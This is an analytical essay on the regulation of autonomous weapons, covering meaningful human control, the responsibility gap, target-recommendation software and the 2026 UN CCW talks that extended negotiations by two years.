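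Hegseth wants soldiers and engineers to adapt the weapons in rapid cycles and test them in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat. Combat testing could conflict with the directive, which requires officials to approve most autonomous weapons before operational use and counts prototypes put into such use as fielded. A combat trial looks much more like operational use than an experiment, so the approval should come first. Rapid software changes raise a similar problem, because substantial changes to the algorithms require another senior review. If engineers update a drone every two weeks, officials will have to decide which updates are substantial, and the department will be under pressure to find that few are.

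## Meaningful human control and the United Nations talks

Campaign groups, the Red Cross and many governments want a stricter rule than the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". For years, most of them have called this stricter rule "meaningful human control". Governments have long argued about such a rule at the United Nations in Geneva, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

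### What people mean by the phrase

Article 36, the British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a paper on its own government's policy. British officials had said that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what kind of control they meant. It asked for meaningful control over each attack. Without the word "meaningful", almost any human involvement could count as control.

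In 2016 the group listed what it thought such control requires. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and where they will use it. Someone has to make a judgement in time for it to matter and be able to step in, and someone has to answer for the outcome. An officer who approves a truck as a target after looking at one still image for eight seconds is easy to hold to account, but has little of this information and almost no time to make a judgement or step in.

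The Red Cross has concentrated on limits that a commander can write into an order. Its 2021 position asked for limits on the types of target, how long and over how large an area a weapon operates, and the scale of its use. It also asked that these weapons be kept away from civilians and supervised by a person who can switch them off. Limits on time and place make the outcome easier to foresee. If 60 vehicles an hour use a road, about 360 will pass a drone that watches one stretch for six hours. In ten minutes only about ten will pass, and a commander with fresh video may already have seen most of them.

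The limit on targets is more controversial. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It illustrates the danger of allowing other targets with a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. Under this rule, a drone searching by itself could attack an army rocket launcher but not a farm truck full of rockets, which is a lawful target only because of its use. A person would have to find the truck and decide whether to attack it.

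In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account with two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second is that what the system does must trace back to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, and who knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

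### One drone and a queue for water

A hypothetical attack illustrates these conditions. A captain wants to destroy rocket launchers that fire from a valley and then hide. She sends an armed drone to search ten kilometres of the valley road for an hour and attack any launcher it finds. After 20 minutes it finds one in a village square, next to 30 people queueing for water, and attacks it.

The detector correctly identified the launcher, but the captain had good reason to wait while those people were beside it. Nobody had designed the drone to look for people, so it would have done the same thing in an empty square. It failed the tracking condition because it responded to her reason for attacking but not to her reason for waiting.

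Engineers could add a rule that the drone must break off if it detects more than three people within 50 metres. That would have saved the people in the queue, if the detector had seen them. It would not save a family indoors, or a crew of three standing next to their launcher with their hands up. The captain could do better by changing the mission. Suppose she has watched a quarry track all morning, seen nobody on it except launcher crews, and sends the drone there for ten minutes. The drone is as crude as before, but it is much less likely to meet anything that would give her a reason to stop. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system includes the people and procedures around the machine, and therefore her choice of road.

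The attack on the square must also be traceable to a person. An engineer at the manufacturer knew that the detector ignored people, but did not know that anyone would send it over a village. The captain, who had been trained to draw a search area on a map, knew about the village but assumed that the drone would avoid crowds. Her army can still discipline her, but neither she nor the engineer understood enough to satisfy the condition. If the manual had contained a clear warning that she didn't read, the condition would probably be met, because she would have been in a position to understand.

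Suppose that she had read the warning and sent the drone anyway. The attack would trace back to her fully, but the 30 people would be no safer, which is why the philosophers require both conditions.

Neither condition requires someone to click "approve" before each attack. This makes the account flexible enough for air defence but hard to turn into law. An inspector could partly test tracking by showing a system pairs of scenes that differ in one important fact, such as the presence of the queue, and checking whether it behaves differently. Testing what a captain understood on the day would be harder.

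### Legal duties and the responsibility gap

The legal argument for human control starts from the law of armed conflict, which places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the United Nations experts' talks, said in March 2026 that some governments see an accountability gap here that calls for new rules, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Because a drone cannot have a legal duty to weigh civilian harm, a person must weigh it, and can do so only with a fair idea of what the drone will hit.

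Opponents reply that commanders already answer for weapons they don't steer, such as artillery shells. Israel told the experts in September that existing law is sufficient and requires a lawful outcome without prescribing how people must reach their decisions. The exchange appears in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript whose wording may not be exact.

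The comparison with artillery is limited because a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, so the gunner can consider what is there. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses an area and a description of the target, and the weapon selects what to strike. A landmine is a closer comparison, since its user doesn't choose the specific target either. Governments decided that general law was not enough for mines and agreed special rules on them, and many of them later banned anti-personnel mines altogether. But they did this by restricting a particular weapon and never had to define meaningful human control.

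The Red Cross takes a position between these two. It told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. In its view, this follows from existing rules. If so, a new treaty would mostly spell out how those rules apply to this technology, which would make the treaty harder to object to but also less of an achievement.

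Philosophers call a related worry the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. He reasoned that the programmers could not foresee the attack, the commander could not predict or prevent it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Panama's delegate made a version of this argument in September, telling the experts that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime.

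Governments can fill part of the gap by making rules about who is responsible. In another UN transcript, Peru praised the draft for recognising that accountability cannot pass to machines. A state is responsible for what its forces do, and it can hold the commander who launches a drone responsible for the result. But a rule that the commander is always responsible does not make the commander guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent or something close to it. A commander who relied in good faith on thorough tests may have committed no crime, even if the strike killed innocent people.

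The same is true of many ordinary mistakes in war, so the gap is not peculiar to machines. It may not even be common. In Zaporizhzhia, people sent drones carrying explosives towards a petrol station in a city, so it is clear where an inquiry into responsibility should start. Human control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for a strike, but a government must also be willing to do so. People prepared, reviewed and approved the attack on the school in Minab, and almost nine months later the American government had still not published its findings on the causes.

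### Fewer mistakes, and the dignity of the people killed

The strongest objection to human control is that machines might make fewer mistakes than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a robot would not shoot out of fear or anger, or to save itself. At a September meeting to prepare for the November conference, Russia said, without giving figures, that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the negative effects of using force, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

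If such figures existed and showed that pilots wrongly attacked civilian vehicles in four attacks out of 100, while a drone choosing its own targets did so in two, a commander who insisted on pilots would be choosing more civilian deaths. Supervision would still be useful, because the drone's mistakes may be of a different kind. If its software misidentifies a local type of water tanker as a launcher, every drone carrying that software may attack every such tanker until somebody notices. Pilots are much less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Someone who watches the drones and can stop them would limit the damage, even if that person were worse than the software at recognising launchers.

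Some opponents of autonomous weapons object to them regardless of their error rate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person is owed a decision by someone who can grasp what it means to kill them, and software that matches a body to a profile reduces that person to data. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has said that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross "a moral red line". WGCU gives the example of a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater.

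It is harder to say why a person killed by a shell fired from 20 kilometres away, by a gunner who never saw them, has been treated with more respect than a person killed by an autonomous weapon. A soldier who kills out of hatred understands the value of a life and destroys it anyway. The officers' account of Lavender raises a similar problem, since somebody decided to attack each junior militant after spending 20 seconds checking that the target was a man. The demand for dignity is very weak if such a decision satisfies it.

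The argument from dignity is more convincing as a reason to ban weapons that target people than as a general test of human control. It has little force when a drone attacks uncrewed radars. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. It also objects on practical grounds, because it can hardly imagine a real battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking the wounded or people trying to surrender. Readers unmoved by the argument from dignity may find this more persuasive.

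### Whether anyone could check

Critics also say that "meaningful" is too vague to enforce. Even the practical measures that the experts discussed set no maximum area or time, which the Red Cross presented as a sign of how modest the measures were. Without a maximum area, two armies could both call their searches limited even if one covered two square kilometres and the other two hundred.

A legal rule can be vague and still work, as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm shows. Verification is the bigger difficulty, because armies are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read their drones' code. After a strike, though, an investigator with access to the mission file could see whether the commander had set limits. Norway wanted to cap the number of attacks a weapon may make before a person has to authorise it again, and a log could record that number too. But the investigator could not tell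 from the log how well the commander understood the weapon. A rule that sets limits would therefore be easier to check than one that requires commanders to understand the weapon, but it would leave out part of what made the phrase "meaningful human control" attractive.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, treats a user's functional understanding of the weapon as a key component of control. Armies could at least test for that understanding before giving someone a drone, for example by asking them what its detector ignores.

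A nominal approval could also satisfy a badly written rule. In experiments, people with no other information often followed a machine's advice even when it was random, so requiring a person's consent may add very little. Several governments saw this danger, including Nigeria, which warned the experts against wording that would permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh, which worried that involvement could become remote or procedural. A better rule would require that the person giving approval have evidence, time and a real chance to refuse, and an investigator could later check the records to see whether these were provided.

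### Why software that recommends targets falls outside

The United Nations talks concern lethal autonomous weapon systems. In a legal paper on target selection, Sari (2026) quotes an earlier description of these systems by the chair. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the person operating it. When Maven Smart System proposes a truck and an officer approves the strike, a person has intervened. A person also intervenes in both sides' accounts of how Lavender is used. A treaty built on this definition could therefore come into force without changing how either system works.

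Software that recommends targets could still affect how the definition applies to weapons. The experts' text excludes some systems that attack a "specific group of targets". According to a UN transcript, in den Bosch recorded on the last evening of the talks that this means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", much as in the American directive. Suppose software lists 200 vehicles, an officer approves the whole list in a minute, and drones go out to attack them. The officer's government could say that the officer had determined the group, so the drones were not autonomous weapons. A critic would answer that the software had determined it. The recorded understanding does not clearly settle the dispute.

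The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The definition could therefore cover some platforms that normally require human approval. If a program could nominate a truck and send a drone to destroy it, and staff could turn off the approval requirement, the program and drone together would arguably be capable of attacking without a person. There is no sign that this describes Maven, since its users order strikes themselves.

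Diplomats had understandable reasons to leave recommenders out. After ten years, they still could not agree on binding rules for weapons, and to regulate decision-support software they would have to decide whether a translation program or a satellite map counts. But the omission matters because recommenders already contribute to far more reported strikes than drones that choose their own targets.

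Article 36 has called for a halt to AI target recommendations, and CSIS has proposed classing targeting software as a weapon system. Both measures would cover systems that recommend targets, but neither is part of these talks. The United Nations addresses such systems in a separate discussion of AI in the military domain. The General Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on that topic in Geneva, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five opponents. The resolution asks governments to share views and consider next steps, but does not limit how fast an officer may approve a list of targets.

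### The text the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty, voluntary guidelines or something in between. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its report is officially dated 4 September because In den Bosch had suggested stopping the clock that evening.

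The phrase for the human role changed several times during the talks. A draft from November 2024 would have banned the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and by the summer the phrase was "human judgement and control". In the last week the chair changed the order to "control and human judgement". None of these versions included the word "meaningful". The programme published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists an event held alongside the September talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

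The new word order affected the text's meaning. Israel supported the change because it feared that "human judgement and control", read as a single idea, would suggest that people must go on controlling a weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is called human, a government might claim that a machine can control itself. Norway was also sceptical, but said it could accept the new order if the rest of the text made clear what human control involves.

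The rest of the text was harder to agree on. One proposed sentence allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the attack would comply with the law. Norway thought this might mean that a decision before launch was always enough, though the law also requires constant care and a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a commander could meet the requirement by determining in good faith that the attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. In the valley, the captain could have met it by deciding that morning that her mission was lawful, even with no way to call off the drone when it reached the square.

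Ireland suggested that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway replied that the wording would require only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for it, not that they control it constantly. Norway's seems the better reading. Even so, the wording would rule out a drone that nobody can reach once jamming begins, if the situation on the ground might change before the drone strikes.

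The governments also disagreed on whether the practical measures, such as limits on targets, time and area, were duties or suggestions. Israel wanted them only "where appropriate". Egypt and the Red Cross said that they could not be optional. The chair's introduction to the list called them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway described as "quite clever". This wording lets all sides accept the list without settling the disagreement.

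The agreed text defines the weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. In August, the Red Cross had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential, and they had been on Article 36's list from the start. Even before these cuts, the draft did not include the ban on targeting people that the Red Cross wanted.

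Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. Such statements have no practical consequences yet because the text is not binding, but they show that some governments thought they were agreeing to very little.

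### Two more years

A majority of the CCW's members supported a treaty when they met for their five-yearly review conference in November. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW members, just over half of the total membership. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots put the number of states supporting a treaty during the conference at more than 95. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, though some of them may prefer a non-binding one.

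Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia had already told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide the form of human control for itself. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

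Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays Politico's and NPR's accounts of the week of talks. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and then blocked formal negotiations, so delegates met informally. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". Both had appeared on NPR's list of countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules, so either the list overstated their support or they softened their positions during the week. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

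Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. They will then recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The final decision uses the word "elaborate". Yeni Şafak cites the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate".

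Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, though Guterres had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is for an instrument itself rather than only elements of one. But Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes, and the governments that prevented a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

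Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum, where a few opponents could not block a vote. Governments frustrated over landmines took a similar route in the 1990s and produced the Ottawa Convention. Such a treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel if they stayed outside it, but it might still influence them. The United States never ratified the landmine ban but, as NPR notes, gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles. But by the 1990s armies had decades of experience with landmines and could judge what they would be giving up. The military value of autonomous drones is still growing, so governments may be less willing to renounce them.
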